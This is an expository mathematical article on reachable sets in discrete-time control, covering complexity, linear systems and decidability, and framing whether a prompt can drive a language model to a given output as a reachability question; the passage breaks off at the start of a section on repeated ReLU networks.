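# Reachable sets in discrete-time control, and whether they can be computed for neural networks

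## What a reachable set is and what it means to compute one

In control theory, the reachable set of a system is the set of all states that some permitted sequence of inputs can drive it to. The state is the information at one moment that, together with later inputs, determines everything the system does next. For a pendulum, it is the angle and the speed. Engineers compute reachable sets, or regions that enclose them, to show, for example, that an automatic insulin pump will keep a patient's blood sugar at or below a stated level as long as the patient's food intake stays within stated limits.

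Neural networks fit the same description. A recurrent network updates a vector of activations at each step, and a language model extends a text by one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. Both have a state that whoever supplies the inputs can partly control. The claim that no prompt can make a model produce a certain output is therefore a claim that the reachable set contains no state with that output. Such a claim covers every admissible input, including those nobody has thought of trying, which makes it valuable for security and hard to establish.

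Computing a reachable set can be hard because the state has many dimensions, because nonlinear dynamics turn simple sets into complicated ones, or because there are many possible input sequences. A system can have any one of these problems without the others. For example, the number of input sequences can grow exponentially with the number of time steps even when the state is a single number and the dynamics are linear.

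### The definitions

A discrete-time control system moves in steps:

$$x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t)), \qquad u(t) \in U.$$

Here $x(t)$ is the state at step $t$, $u(t)$ is the input, $f$ is a fixed rule, and $U$ is the set of values that the input may take. An input sequence is admissible if it obeys the stated limits; in the plainest case this just means that every term lies in $U$. The number of steps under consideration is the horizon. From an initial state $x_0$, the set reachable at exactly $T$ steps is

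$$R_T(x_0) = \{\, z : \text{there exist } u(0), \dots, u(T-1) \in U \text{ such that } x(0) = x_0 \text{ leads to } x(T) = z \,\}.$$

The set reachable within $T$ steps collects everything up to that point, and the set for an unbounded horizon collects everything at any finite time:

$$R_{\le T}(x_0) = \bigcup_{t=0}^{T} R_t(x_0), \qquad R(x_0) = \bigcup_{t \ge 0} R_t(x_0).$$

The reachable set from a set of initial states is the union of the reachable sets from each state in it. *Mathematical Control Theory* (Sontag, 1998) defines the exact-time and unbounded-time versions this way for general systems.

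A state belongs to the reachable set if at least one admissible sequence leads to it, no matter how rare that sequence is or how hard it is to find.

The set of states reachable in exactly $T$ steps is the same as the set reachable within $T$ steps if $x_0$ is an equilibrium, meaning that some constant input holds the system there. The system can wait at $x_0$ before it moves, so it can reach in $T+1$ steps whatever it can reach in $T$, and Sontag concludes that the sets are nested. If $x_0$ is not an equilibrium, the sets for different times may have no states in common.

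### One number as the state

Take $x(t+1) = x(t)/2 + u(t)$, starting from 0. Each input counts in full when it arrives and loses half its weight at every later step, so after three steps

$$x(3) = \tfrac{1}{4}u(0) + \tfrac{1}{2}u(1) + u(2).$$

If $u$ can be any number in $[-1, 1]$, the largest possible state is $0.25 + 0.5 + 1 = 1.75$ and the smallest is $-1.75$. The inputs can produce everything between, so the reachable set is the interval $[-1.75, 1.75]$. If $u$ can only be $-1$ or $1$, the eight input sequences lead to eight different states, spaced 0.5 apart: $\pm 0.25$, $\pm 0.75$, $\pm 1.25$ and $\pm 1.75$.

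| Steps | Set for inputs in [−1, 1] | Number of points for inputs in {−1, 1} | Spacing of the points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | [−1, 1] | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | [−1.5, 1.5] | 4 | 1 |
| 3 | [−1.75, 1.75] | 8 | 0.5 |
| 10 | about [−1.998, 1.998] | 1,024 | about 0.004 |
| 20 | about [−1.999998, 1.999998] | 1,048,576 | about 0.000004 |

The number of points doubles at each step. At every step, their convex hull (the smallest convex set that contains them, which on a line is the interval from the leftmost point to the rightmost) is the interval in the second column, which two numbers describe completely. So a finite set of inputs, such as a language model's vocabulary, can give a reachable set that is much harder to write down than the one for a continuous range of inputs.

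A reachable set with many points can still be easy to check. In this example, the points after $T$ steps are exactly the odd multiples of $2^{1-T}$ between the two ends of the interval. To find out whether 0.3 is reachable in twenty steps, we can multiply it by $2^{19}$ and see that the result isn't an odd whole number, without listing a million points. The problem would be harder for a set with exponentially many points and no pattern to exploit.

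The example also shows how the set reachable at exactly three steps can differ from the set reachable within three steps. With inputs in $[-1, 1]$, the start is an equilibrium because $u = 0$ keeps the state at 0. The intervals are therefore nested, and the two sets are equal. With inputs in $\{-1, 1\}$, the state can't stay at 0, and the sets for different times are disjoint, so eight points are reachable at exactly three steps and $1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15$ within three steps.

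Over an unbounded horizon, the continuous inputs give the open interval $(-2, 2)$. The state can get arbitrarily close to 2 but never reaches it. Fijalkow, Ouaknine and colleagues (2018), in *On the Decidability of Reachability in Linear Time-Invariant Systems*, show something similar in higher dimensions for linear systems that settle to zero without input. When the inputs come from a convex polytope around the origin and the set reachable from the origin is full-dimensional, that set is bounded, convex and open. Membership is difficult to decide for points on the boundary, because searching over longer horizons finds reachable states ever closer to the point but never settles whether the point itself is reachable.

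With inputs in $\{-1, 1\}$, the unbounded set consists of all fractions between $-2$ and $2$ whose denominator is a power of two. These points come arbitrarily close to every number in the interval, but they do not include numbers such as 1/3. If the factor is 1/3 instead of 1/2, no point lies in the middle third of the hull after the first step or any later one, and the same gap repeats at ever smaller scales. The points then gather around a Cantor set, which has total length zero, so almost all of the hull is unreachable even though the hull is still an interval.

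### The recursion, and when it breaks

Enumerating input sequences is rarely the right way to compute a reachable set. The alternative is to push whole sets forward:

$$R_0 = \{x_0\}, \qquad R_{t+1} = f(R_t, U) = \{\, f(z, u) : z \in R_t,\ u \in U \,\}.$$

Any path of $t+1$ steps passes through some state at step $t$, and that state lies in $R_t$, so the right side contains everything in the left side. Conversely, some admissible input sequence leads to each state in $R_t$, and the sequence stays admissible when any input from $U$ is appended, so the left side contains everything in the right side. Sontag proves the general version, $R_{s+t}(x) = R_s(R_t(x))$, by cutting and joining paths in the same way.

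The recursion needs only the states the system can be in now, not how it reached them. In the system $x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t)$ with $u$ in $\{-1, 1\}$, twenty steps allow 1,048,576 input sequences, but these end in only 21 different states because the order of the inputs doesn't matter. An algorithm that stores states rather than sequences therefore needs very little computation. In the halving example, different input sequences of the same length always end in different states, so storing states one by one saves nothing.

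Appending any input from $U$ is valid only if the earlier inputs don't restrict the later ones, and some constraints make them do so. Suppose in the halving example that the absolute values of all the inputs must sum to at most 1. After one step the reachable set is $[-1, 1]$. Applying the recursion with $U = [-1, 1]$ gives $[-1.5, 1.5]$ after two steps, but the true set is still $[-1, 1]$, since $|u(0)/2 + u(1)|$ can't be larger than $|u(0)| + |u(1)|$. The recursion gives too large a set because it allows $u(1) = 1$ from the state 1, even though reaching that state requires $u(0) = 1$, which forces $u(1) = 0$.

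The remedy is to put the missing information into the state. Let the state be the pair $(x, b)$, where $b$ is the budget that remains, with

$$x(t+1) = \tfrac{1}{2}x(t) + u(t), \qquad b(t+1) = b(t) - |u(t)|, \qquad |u(t)| \le b(t).$$

The pair $(1, 0)$ now leads only to $(0.5, 0)$, while $(0, 1)$ can still lead to $(1, 0)$. The recursion holds again for pairs, provided that each pair has its own set of permitted inputs, and dropping $b$ at the end gives the reachable values of $x$. This adds a dimension to the state. A limit on prompt length works the same way, with the number of tokens left in place of $b$, and a ban on repeating the previous input would require the state to include that input. Ignoring the coupling gives $[-1.5, 1.5]$, which is too large, but the error is harmless if the aim is safety because this set contains the true one.

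Sometimes the dynamics, rather than the limits, depend on the past. In *GenCtrl*, Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) model a conversation with a generative model as a control system in which each reply depends on all the earlier replies and prompts. They call the single reply the state, but the recursion would hold only if the state were the whole transcript.

### Outputs, and the same set read backward

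Often we care only about some measurement $h(x)$ of the state, such as the next token or a score for how formal a text is. The reachable output set at step $T$ is then the image $h(R_T)$. Cheng and colleagues define reachability for dialogues in this way, with measurements as simple as the length of the reply. The computation can be large even when the output set is small, because the recursion runs on states, and two states with the same output now can have different outputs at the next step. An algorithm that keeps only the output therefore generally loses information it needs to continue.

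One can also start from the target. The backward reachable set of a target set $B$ at $T$ steps contains every state from which some admissible sequence leads into $B$:

$$C_T(B) = \{\, x : R_T(x) \text{ contains a point of } B \,\}.$$

In the halving example with inputs in $[-1, 1]$, suppose the states from 1.8 upward are dangerous. A state $x$ can enter that region in one step if $x/2 + 1 \ge 1.8$, which means $x \ge 1.6$. The threshold is 1.2 for two steps and 0.4 for three, so the initial state 0 cannot reach danger in three steps. The forward computation leads to the same conclusion, since 1.75 is less than 1.8, but the backward computation also shows which other initial states can reach danger in three steps.

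*Basics of Reachability Analysis*, which introduces the methods of a software toolbox, restricts the computation of backward sets in discrete time to systems whose rule $f$ is invertible. It adds that a degenerate linear system has an unbounded backward set, which available tools can't handle. These limits seem to come from the formulas and tools more than from the definition of a backward set. The definition doesn't use an inverse, and *Semidefinite Outer Approximation of the Backward Reachable Set* (2018) sets up the backward problem for polynomial maps without assuming that they are invertible.

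A state's forward and backward sets can be very different. Sontag asks readers for a one-dimensional linear system in which every state can reach 0 but 0 can reach no other state. One such system is $x(t+1) = 0$, where the backward set of 0 is the whole line and the forward set of 0 contains only 0.

Controllability requires more than being able to reach some target from some initial state. A system is controllable if every target in a stated set is reachable from every initial state under consideration. In the classical definition, both sets are the entire state space. The halving system with inputs in $[-1, 1]$ is not controllable in this classical sense, because it can't get from 0 to 5. It is controllable on the targets $[-1, 1]$ from initial states in $[-8, 8]$, and four steps are enough. Starting from 8, the reachable interval after three steps is $[-0.75, 2.75]$, which misses part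 of the target set, and after four it is $[-1.375, 2.375]$, which covers it. If a model is not controllable on some set of outputs, a particular output may still be reachable from a particular initial state, because the failure may involve only a few initial states.

### Who chooses the input

The definition doesn't specify who or what chooses $u$. Sontag writes of controlling one state to another, as an engineer would by choosing $u$. Limon, Bravo and colleagues, in *Robust MPC of constrained nonlinear systems based on interval arithmetic*, use reachable sets to predict how a system may evolve under all possible uncertainties, which nobody chooses. The set is the same in both cases, but an engineer uses it to see where the system can be steered, while someone worried about disturbances or attackers uses it to see what might happen. A proof that no admissible disturbance leads to a crash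 also proves that no attack within the same limits does.

When a controller and an adversary both act on a system, the order of their choices matters, because requiring a suitable control for each disturbance is a weaker condition than requiring one control that works for every disturbance. Let $x(t+1) = x(t)/2 + u(t) + w(t)$, where the disturbance $w$ is either $-0.5$ or $0.5$, and suppose the controller wants to keep the state at exactly 0. If it sees $w$ before acting, it can choose $u = -w$ and succeed. If it must choose $u$ first, no single choice works for both values of $w$.

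*Backward Reachability Analysis of Perturbed Continuous-Time Linear Systems Using Set Propagation* (Wetzlinger and Althoff, 2023) bases its definitions on this order. If the target is a goal, the set contains the states from which a single input trajectory reaches the target under every disturbance. If the target is unsafe, the set contains the states from which, for every input trajectory, some disturbance drives the system into the target.

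According to *Basics of Reachability Analysis*, the recursion from one period to the next also fails if the controller fixes its whole sequence of inputs in advance or learns the whole disturbance in advance, but it works if the controller may revise its choice at every step. *On the Convergence of the Backward Reachable Sets* (2022) builds this revision into its definition. It starts with the states that some input can send into the target in one step whatever the disturbance, then repeats that step.

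### Four ways of computing it

"Computing the reachable set" can mean at least four tasks. The most ambitious is to describe the whole set with a list, a formula or a system of inequalities that can be used to answer further questions. The interval $[-1.75, 1.75]$ is such a description. A smaller task is to decide whether a given target belongs to the set. This can be much easier than listing the set, as the odd multiples showed, but it can still be too hard. LaValle (2020), in *Reachable set*, considers motion-planning algorithms that must return a trajectory whenever the target is reachable and report failure otherwise, and finds this standard too difficult "except for very limited cases".

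The third task is to bound the set. An outer approximation contains the reachable set, and an inner approximation lies inside it. If an outer approximation contains no dangerous state, the system is safe. If an inner approximation contains a dangerous state, some admissible sequence leads to danger. The question stays open if an outer approximation contains a dangerous state or an inner approximation contains none. In the halving example with inputs in $\{-1, 1\}$, the hull $[-1.75, 1.75]$ is an outer approximation after three steps. Since 2 lies outside the hull, it is unreachable at that time. The hull does contain 0, which is also unreachable then, so if 0 were a dangerous state, the overlap would be a false alarm.

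Chen and Sankaranarayanan's *Reachability Analysis for Cyber-Physical Systems* illustrates this with two versions of an automatic insulin controller. The computed enclosure proves that the patient's blood glucose stays below 260 milligrams per decilitre for 24 hours with one version, but the same kind of analysis fails to establish the bound for the other. The patient using the second version may be in danger, or the enclosure may be too loose, and the method gives no concrete sequence of events to show which.

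Outer approximations are popular because they remain valid when computed recursively. If a set contains $R_t$, then any enclosure of its image under $f$ contains $R_{t+1}$, so an algorithm can replace each complicated set with a slightly larger simple one, such as a box. Limon and colleagues use intervals in this way for nonlinear systems and report that it takes only slightly more computation than predicting a single undisturbed trajectory. However, the excess accumulates, and after enough steps the enclosure may be too large to exclude anything of interest.

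When the target is a goal instead of a danger, someone who needs assurance that a state can reach it wants an inner approximation of the backward set, since every state in that approximation can reach the goal. Wetzlinger and Althoff therefore aim for inner approximations when the target is a goal and outer approximations when it is unsafe.

The last task is to estimate the set from samples by drawing input sequences at random, running the system and recording where it ends up. Every recorded state of a faithfully simulated system is reachable, so a sample is a very small inner approximation. One bad outcome is enough to prove that the system can be unsafe, but a sample without any is much weaker evidence that it is safe. In the halving example with $u$ drawn uniformly from $[-1, 1]$, the states above 1.7 after three steps take up more than one per cent of the reachable interval. A random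 input sequence ends there only about once in 48,000 tries, because all three inputs have to be close to 1. A thousand random runs have about a 98 per cent chance of missing the region.

Longer horizons make this worse, and the problem also occurs in realistic systems. Chen and Sankaranarayanan mention some in which nearly 100 million random simulations missed a violation that a more exhaustive method found quite easily. A search can do better than random simulation by measuring how close each run came to the unsafe set and adjusting the inputs to get closer. They call this falsification and note that it has had more success in industry than attempts at proof, although it can still miss violations.

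Sampling can come with a statistical guarantee. Cheng and colleagues divide the possible outputs into finitely many bins and calculate how many samples are enough to hit, with a chosen confidence, every bin whose probability exceeds a chosen threshold. A bin's probability is the chance that an input drawn from the sampling distribution produces an output in that bin. This may be the right quantity for judging what ordinary users will encounter, but an attacker does not draw prompts from that distribution and would probably look for outputs in the bins below the threshold.

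### How hard a problem can be

Complexity theory classifies problems by how the time or memory needed to solve them grows with the size of the instance. Here, the size is the length of a full description of $f$, $U$, the start, the target and the horizon. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time, so doubling the size multiplies the time by at most some fixed factor. Reachability at a fixed horizon for a linear system with inputs from a polytope is in P because it reduces to a linear program, as Fijalkow and colleagues point out.

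NP contains the problems whose yes-answers have a short proof that one can check in polynomial time. Reachability within a modest number of steps is in NP if $f$ is quick to evaluate and the inputs are short to write down. The proof is the input sequence, and one checks it by running the system. Finding the sequence may be harder than checking it. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, in the sense that a polynomial-time algorithm for one of them would give a polynomial-time algorithm for every problem in NP. No one has found such an algorithm, and most researchers expect that none exists.

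Deciding whether some selection from a list of whole numbers adds up to a given total is a well-known NP-complete problem. It is also a reachability problem for the one-dimensional rule $x(t+1) = x(t) + a(t)u(t)$, where $a(t)$ is the next number on the list and $u(t)$ is 0 or 1. If all the numbers are positive and $u(t)$ may take any value between 0 and 1, the total can be reached whenever it lies between zero and the sum of the list. The discrete choices alone make the original problem hard, since the rule is linear and one-dimensional.

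Membership in NP guarantees short proofs of danger but not of safety, which matters for security. A dangerous input is itself a short proof of danger. An outer approximation can be a short proof that no dangerous input exists, but only if it happens to be tight enough.

PSPACE contains the problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, however long the computation takes. Reachability is in PSPACE when the horizon is unbounded and the set of states is finite but large. A device with $k$ bits of memory has $2^k$ states. Sontag shows that with $n$ states, any reachable target can be reached in at most $n - 1$ steps, since a longer path would visit some state twice and the loop could be cut out. But a path of almost $2^k$ steps may be far too long to write down as a proof that the target is reachable.

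Deciding whether a path exists nevertheless takes little memory. An algorithm can try every state as a possible midpoint, then check each half of the path the same way, down to single steps. This takes an enormous amount of time, but the algorithm stores only one midpoint at a time for each of about $k$ levels of halving, or roughly $k^2$ bits in total. P is contained in NP, and NP in PSPACE. Most researchers believe that the three are different, but no one has proved even that P differs from PSPACE.

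These complexity classes all describe the worst case over an infinite family of instances. Even if reachability is NP-complete for some type of network, it may still be quick to decide for a particular network of that type, or for most of the networks that people build.

A problem is undecidable if no algorithm answers it correctly on every instance, however much time and memory it has. Reachability is decidable with a fixed horizon and finitely many inputs, because an algorithm can in principle try every input sequence. With an unbounded horizon, it can be undecidable even for linear systems. Fijalkow and colleagues prove this for inputs that come from a finite union of affine subspaces (points, lines, planes and their higher-dimensional counterparts, not necessarily through the origin). Their problem is still semi-decidable, because an algorithm can check horizons 0, 1, 2 and so on, and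 will eventually find a path if the target is reachable. If the target is unreachable, this search runs forever, and no algorithm can detect this in every case.

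## A linear system with bounded inputs

The halving system had a single number as its state. A linear system with $n$ numbers in its state and $m$ inputs follows the rule

$$x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t),$$

where the $n \times n$ matrix $A$ describes how the state evolves on its own and the $n \times m$ matrix $B$ describes how the inputs enter. Applying the rule $T$ times gives

$$x(T) = A^T x(0) + \sum_{i=0}^{T-1} A^i B\, u(T-1-i).$$

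The state at time $T$ is the sum of $A^T x(0)$ and a term that depends only on the inputs. The set reachable from $x(0)$ at time $T$ is therefore the set reachable from the origin, shifted by $A^T x(0)$, so it is enough to study reachability from the origin.

### The rank test

Suppose first that the inputs can be any real numbers. The states reachable from the origin in $T$ steps are then all the combinations of the columns of $B, AB, \dots, A^{T-1}B$, which form a subspace. The subspace can grow with $T$, but it stops growing after at most $n$ steps, because the Cayley–Hamilton theorem makes $A^n$ a combination of lower powers of $A$. So the system can reach every state exactly when the matrix

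$$[\,B \;\; AB \;\; \cdots \;\; A^{n-1}B\,]$$

has rank $n$. Ordinary elimination finds the rank in polynomial time. The same matrix describes the reachable subspace in continuous time, as Dantam and Pouly (2021), in *On the Decidability of Reachability in Continuous Time Linear Time-Invariant Systems*, explain.

One of their examples is a car with a booster at each end. In discrete time, with position $p$ and velocity $v$, it becomes

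$$p(t+1) = p(t) + v(t), \qquad v(t+1) = v(t) + u(t).$$

Engineers call this the double integrator, because the inputs add up to the velocity and the velocities add up to the position. The vectors $B = (0,1)$ and $AB = (1,1)$ are linearly independent, so the car can get from the origin to any position and velocity in two steps. To stop at position 100 that quickly, it needs an input of 100 followed by −100.

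If the boosters can only deliver inputs between −1 and 1, the same trip takes 20 steps, ten of full acceleration and ten of full braking. We therefore can't infer much from a passed rank test about which states bounded inputs can reach in a given time. A failed test is more informative, because a state outside the subspace is unreachable from the origin under any bound.

### Inputs in a box

The Minkowski sum of two sets, written $X \oplus Y$, contains every $x + y$ with $x$ in $X$ and $y$ in $Y$. If $U$ is the box in which each of the $m$ inputs lies in $[-1, 1]$, the formula for $x(T)$ becomes

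$$R_T(0) = BU \oplus ABU \oplus \cdots \oplus A^{T-1}BU.$$

Each term is a sum of $m$ line segments, one for each input. A zonotope is a convex set formed by adding line segments, called generators, to a centre point. To advance by one step, an algorithm multiplies the existing generators by $A$ and appends the columns of $B$, so $T$ steps produce $mT$ generators.

For the double integrator, $x(2) = (u(0),\, u(0)+u(1))$. The reachable set after two steps is a parallelogram of area 4 with corners $(1,2)$, $(1,0)$, $(-1,0)$ and $(-1,-2)$. The third step adds the generator $A^2B = (2,1)$ and turns the parallelogram into a hexagon of area 16 with corners $(3,3)$, $(3,1)$, $(1,-1)$, $(-3,-3)$, $(-3,-1)$ and $(-1,1)$. Of the eight input sequences that use only the extreme values −1 and 1, six lead to the corners and the other two end inside the hexagon, at $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$.

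| Steps | Sequences of extreme inputs | Generators | Corners | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 8 | 3 | 6 | 16 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 10 | 20 | 660 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 20 | 40 | 5,320 |

The number of extreme input sequences doubles at every step, but the description of the reachable set grows by only one generator. This depends on the inputs filling a whole interval, as in the halving system.

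The choice of description matters more in higher dimensions. A zonotope with 100 generators in ten dimensions can have almost four trillion corners, but 1,000 numbers are enough to list its generators. According to *Reach Set Approximation through Decomposition with Low-dimensional Sets and High-dimensional Matrices* (Bogomolov, Forets and colleagues, 2018), adding two sets in $n$ dimensions takes on the order of $n$ operations for zonotopes and $2^n$ for polyhedra stored as lists of inequalities.

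### Questions about a fixed horizon

Often the question is only how far the state can go in one direction. The support function of a set $X$ gives, for each direction $\ell$, the largest value of $\ell^\top x$ over all $x$ in $X$. The support function of a Minkowski sum is the sum of the support functions, so for inputs in the box

$$\max_{x \in R_T(0)} \ell^\top x = \sum_{i=0}^{T-1} \sum_{j=1}^{m} \left| \ell^\top A^i b_j \right|,$$

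where $b_j$ is column $j$ of $B$. An algorithm can start with $\ell$, multiply it by $A^\top$ again and again, and add up the products with the columns of $B$. It handles one vector at a time and never builds the zonotope.

The car cannot be at position 3 and standing still after three steps. Separate limits on position and velocity don't rule this out, because the point $(3,0)$ lies in the smallest box around the hexagon. But in the direction $(1,-1)$, the three generators contribute 1, 0 and 1, so every reachable state satisfies $p - v \le 2$, which $(3,0)$ violates. With a fourth step, the car can reach $(3,0)$ by accelerating once, coasting for two steps and braking.

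A linear program can decide whether a target is reachable, which helps in higher dimensions, where finding a separating direction by hand is difficult. The unknowns are the $mT$ inputs, each bounded by $-1 \le u_j(t) \le 1$, and $n$ equations require the final state to equal the target. Standard algorithms solve this in time polynomial in $n$, $m$ and $T$. If the target is reachable, the solver returns inputs that lead to it. If not, linear programming duality guarantees a direction that separates the target from the reachable set, as $(1,-1)$ did for the car. This direction gives a short proof of unreachability. Such short proofs are not guaranteed when a reachability problem is NP-complete.

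A high-dimensional set can be easy to bound in a few directions but infeasible to describe completely by inequalities. Bogomolov and colleagues cite a bound under which approximating a convex set in $n$ dimensions to relative accuracy $\varepsilon$ can take on the order of $1/\varepsilon^{n-1}$ directions. For one per cent accuracy in ten dimensions, that is about $10^{18}$ directions.

### From thousands of variables to a billion

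Two groups have used this difference to analyse very large systems. Both start from continuous-time physical models and can check them at discrete steps, which replaces the matrix of the differential equation with a matrix exponential.

Bogomolov and colleagues allow bounded inputs that vary over time. They split the state into pairs of variables and do the set computations in two dimensions, while the matrix computations stay in the full dimension. They can skip any pair that the safety property doesn't involve. On a circuit model with 10,913 variables, they proved upper limits on two of the variables over 4,000 steps in 435 seconds, compared with about 34,400 seconds for an earlier tool, Hylaa.

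The method's drawback is that it computes only an outer approximation. How well it worked depended more on how many variables a question involved than on the dimension of the state. At the same step size, it failed to prove properties of two smaller models, with 270 and 1,006 variables, although Hylaa proved both. Those properties involved combinations of half or all of the variables, so the errors from many pairs added up. When Bogomolov and colleagues tried to bound all the variables of the large circuit, in a continuous-time analysis, the computation ran past its limit of 100,000 seconds. Bounding a single variable took about 1,380 seconds.

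Bak, Tran and Johnson (2018), in *Numerical Verification of Affine Systems with up to a Billion Dimensions*, handled much larger systems but addressed a narrower question. They ask whether some permitted initial state leads to an unsafe state at one of the sampled times up to a fixed limit. Their systems have a constant forcing term but no time-varying inputs, so only the initial state is uncertain.

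The obstacle is the matrix exponential, which is usually dense even when the original matrix is almost all zeros. For a million variables, it would take up about 8 terabytes. But if the initial states vary in only $i$ directions and the safety property depends on only $o$ combinations of variables, the linear program needs just an $o \times i$ matrix at each step. Bak and colleagues compute this matrix with either $i$ simulations forward from the initial directions or $o$ simulations of the transposed system from the outputs, whichever is fewer. They run each simulation in a Krylov subspace, the span of a vector and its repeated products with the system matrix.

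Bak and colleagues' largest example models heat spreading through a block, on a grid with 1,000 points along each side. Part of the block starts at a temperature between 0.9 and 1.1, and the rest starts at 0. The computed maximum temperature at the centre over 1,000 steps is 0.00877. A grid with ten points per side gives 0.02966, so the size of the model matters for accuracy. They report about 30 hours of computation in their text but 13 hours and 26 minutes in their table of runtimes.

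This example has nearly as much helpful structure as a system can have. It has one uncertain number and one output, so the set of possible states at each step is a line segment in a billion-dimensional space, and one simulation determines the whole answer. The matrix is symmetric and has about seven nonzero entries per row. A less extreme example has 2.7 million copies of a helicopter model, with eight uncertain variables in each copy and a single output. It has 76 million variables in total and took 79 minutes. The method can also handle a million variables that are all uncertain, if the property depends on fewer than about 100 combinations of them.

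These results are numerical, not strict proofs, because Bak and colleagues use floating-point arithmetic with an error target of $10^{-6}$ and don't check what happens between the sampled times. They also leave out the varying inputs that make this a control problem. Adding these inputs need not take much more computation when there are few outputs, since the support function requires only the products of $\ell$ with powers of $A^\top$, and the transposed simulations compute the same kind of vectors.

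High dimension alone therefore does not necessarily prevent us from computing reachable sets. Nonlinearity is a much greater obstacle. Chen and Sankaranarayanan report that set-based methods can handle over a billion variables for linear systems but only tens for nonlinear ones.

### Without a limit on the number of steps

All of these computations stop at a fixed horizon. Without one, an algorithm needs another rule for when to stop searching. Finding such a rule can be very difficult for linear systems, even those with few dimensions and no inputs.

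The difficulty already appears in sequences of integers. A linear recurrence of order $d$ computes each term as a fixed linear combination of the previous $d$ terms. For example, $x_n = 2x_{n-1} - 5x_{n-2}$ with $x_0 = x_1 = 1$ gives 1, 1, −3, −11, −7, 41, 117, 29, −527, .... The Skolem Problem is to decide whether a given sequence ever contains a zero. The Positivity Problem is to decide whether all its terms are at least zero. Both are easy to decide in this example, because every term is odd, so none is zero, and the third term is negative. But no one has found a method that decides either problem for every recurrence.

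The Skolem Problem and the Positivity Problem are both reachability problems. If the state consists of the last $d$ terms of the sequence, it evolves linearly without inputs. The Skolem Problem is then to decide whether the state ever enters a certain subspace of dimension $d-1$, and the Positivity Problem is to decide whether it stays on one side of that subspace. The Skolem Problem is decidable up to order 4 but remains open at order 5. In geometric terms, according to *On the Subspace Orbit Problem and the Simultaneous Skolem Problem* (2026), it is unknown whether an algorithm can decide if a linear system in five dimensions ever reaches a given four-dimensional subspace. Apart from degenerate cases, a nonzero sequence has only finitely many zeros, but according to *Conjectural Decidability of the Skolem Problem* (2026), none of the known proofs of this gives a way to compute them.

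*Positivity of arbitrary-order P-recursive sequences with a unique dominant root* (Li, 2026) credits Ouaknine and Worrell with algorithms for Positivity up to order 5, and up to order 9 when the characteristic polynomial has no repeated roots. Positivity is at least as hard as the Skolem Problem, because an algorithm for Positivity would also solve Skolem.

Fijalkow and colleagues show how the difficulty of reaching a given state depends on the set of permitted inputs:

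| Permitted inputs | Reaching a target over an unbounded horizon |
|---|---|
| A linear or affine subspace | Decidable in polynomial time |
| An affine subspace together with the origin | At least as hard as the Skolem Problem |
| A convex polytope | At least as hard as the Positivity Problem |
| A finite union of affine subspaces | Undecidable |

The polynomial-time algorithm for subspaces comes from earlier work by Kannan and Lipton.

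Their argument for convex polytopes uses Markov chains. Let $M$ be the transition matrix of a chain that starts in state 2. The problem is to decide whether there is a number of steps $n$ after which the chain is in state 1 with probability at least one half. Earlier work had shown that an algorithm for this problem would solve the Positivity Problem. Fijalkow and colleagues turn it into a problem about a linear system whose state holds the chain's probability distribution and three extra numbers, $q$, $r$ and $s$. At each step the system multiplies the distribution by $M$, resets $q$ and $r$ to 0 and keeps $s$. The input may then remove some probability from the distribution. It adds the total amount removed to both $r$ and $s$, and it adds to $q$ any amount up to what it removed from state 1. The permitted inputs form a convex polytope.

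The target is an empty distribution with $q = 1/2$ and $r = s = 1$. The value of $r$ resets at every step, so $r = 1$ means the last input removed a total probability of 1. The value of $s$ is the running total, so $s = 1$ means no earlier input removed anything. To reach the target, the controller must therefore wait and then remove the whole distribution in one step. $q$ can then reach 1/2 only if state 1 has probability at least 1/2 at that step, so the target is reachable exactly when the answer to the Markov question is yes.

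If the probabilities converge, the question is hard only when the limit for state 1 is exactly 1/2. The probability of state 1 may then oscillate around 1/2 or approach it from below, and the answer can depend on ever smaller differences from 1/2.

Fijalkow and colleagues prove that reachability is undecidable when the input set is a union of subspaces, starting from a problem about products of matrices that is known to be undecidable. They give each matrix its own block of the state and let the inputs move a vector from one block to the next. The times of the moves determine the powers of the matrices in the product. A finite list of input vectors is also such a union, but the proof uses subspaces with infinitely many points, so it doesn't show that reachability is undecidable for finite lists.

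Fijalkow and colleagues' main positive result covers systems that start at the origin and satisfy three conditions. The inputs must form a bounded polytope with 0 in its relative interior, so that the controller can push both ways along every direction the inputs span. All eigenvalues of $A$ must have absolute value below 1, so that the state decays to zero without input. Some power of $A$ must have only real eigenvalues. The algorithm runs two searches in parallel, one for a way to reach the target over longer and longer horizons, and one for a hyperplane that separates the target from the reachable set. The reachable set can have infinitely many faces, and a separating hyperplane with rational coefficients may not exist even when the target is unreachable. But they prove that there is always one whose coefficients are roots of integer polynomials. There are countably many such hyperplanes,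 so the search can go through them one by one.

The condition on eigenvalues excludes some very simple systems. Suppose that $A$ halves a vector in the plane and rotates it by an angle $\theta$, and that the input can add between 0 and 1 to the first coordinate. Starting from the origin, the first coordinate can get arbitrarily close to

$$\sum_{n=0}^{\infty} \max(0,\; 2^{-n}\cos n\theta)$$

but no higher. If $\theta$ is a right angle, the sum is 16/15. If $\theta$ is not a rational multiple of $\pi$, the signs of the cosines never settle into a repeating pattern, and Fijalkow and colleagues don't know whether the sum is the root of an integer polynomial.

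A related problem is deciding whether a linear system with inputs stays out of a half-space. *Positivity of Second-Order Nearly Linearly Recurrent Sequences* (Shirmohammadi and Worrell, 2025) gives an algorithm for a special case of this problem, restricted to recurrences of order 2. The algorithm depends on a proof that certain infinite sums of absolute values, similar to the support function as $T$ goes to infinity, are transcendental, meaning that they are not roots of any nonzero polynomial with integer coefficients. Such a sum can't equal a rational threshold, so adding up enough terms eventually shows which of the two is larger.

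For a stable system with bounded inputs, only an exact tie causes this problem. The later terms of the support function shrink geometrically, so a finite sum and a bound on the remainder enclose its value as tightly as needed. An engineer who wants to keep a stable system a fixed distance from unsafe states can usually avoid the problem by requiring a slightly larger margin.

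## A narrow ReLU network applied repeatedly

Linear systems whose inputs fill a box are easy to analyse over a fixed horizon, in some cases even with a billion state variables. The problem can become much harder if the inputs come from a finite list instead of an interval, or if the rule uses different affine formulas in different parts of the state space. A ReLU network with only a few neurons per layer, applied repeatedly to its own output, is a rule of this piecewise affine kind, and it can also simulate inputs from a finite list.

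### Choosing from a list of numbers

Subset sum, the NP-complete problem from the first section, asks whether some selection from a list of positive whole numbers $A(1), \dots, A(n)$ adds up to a given target. As a reachability problem, it has the rule

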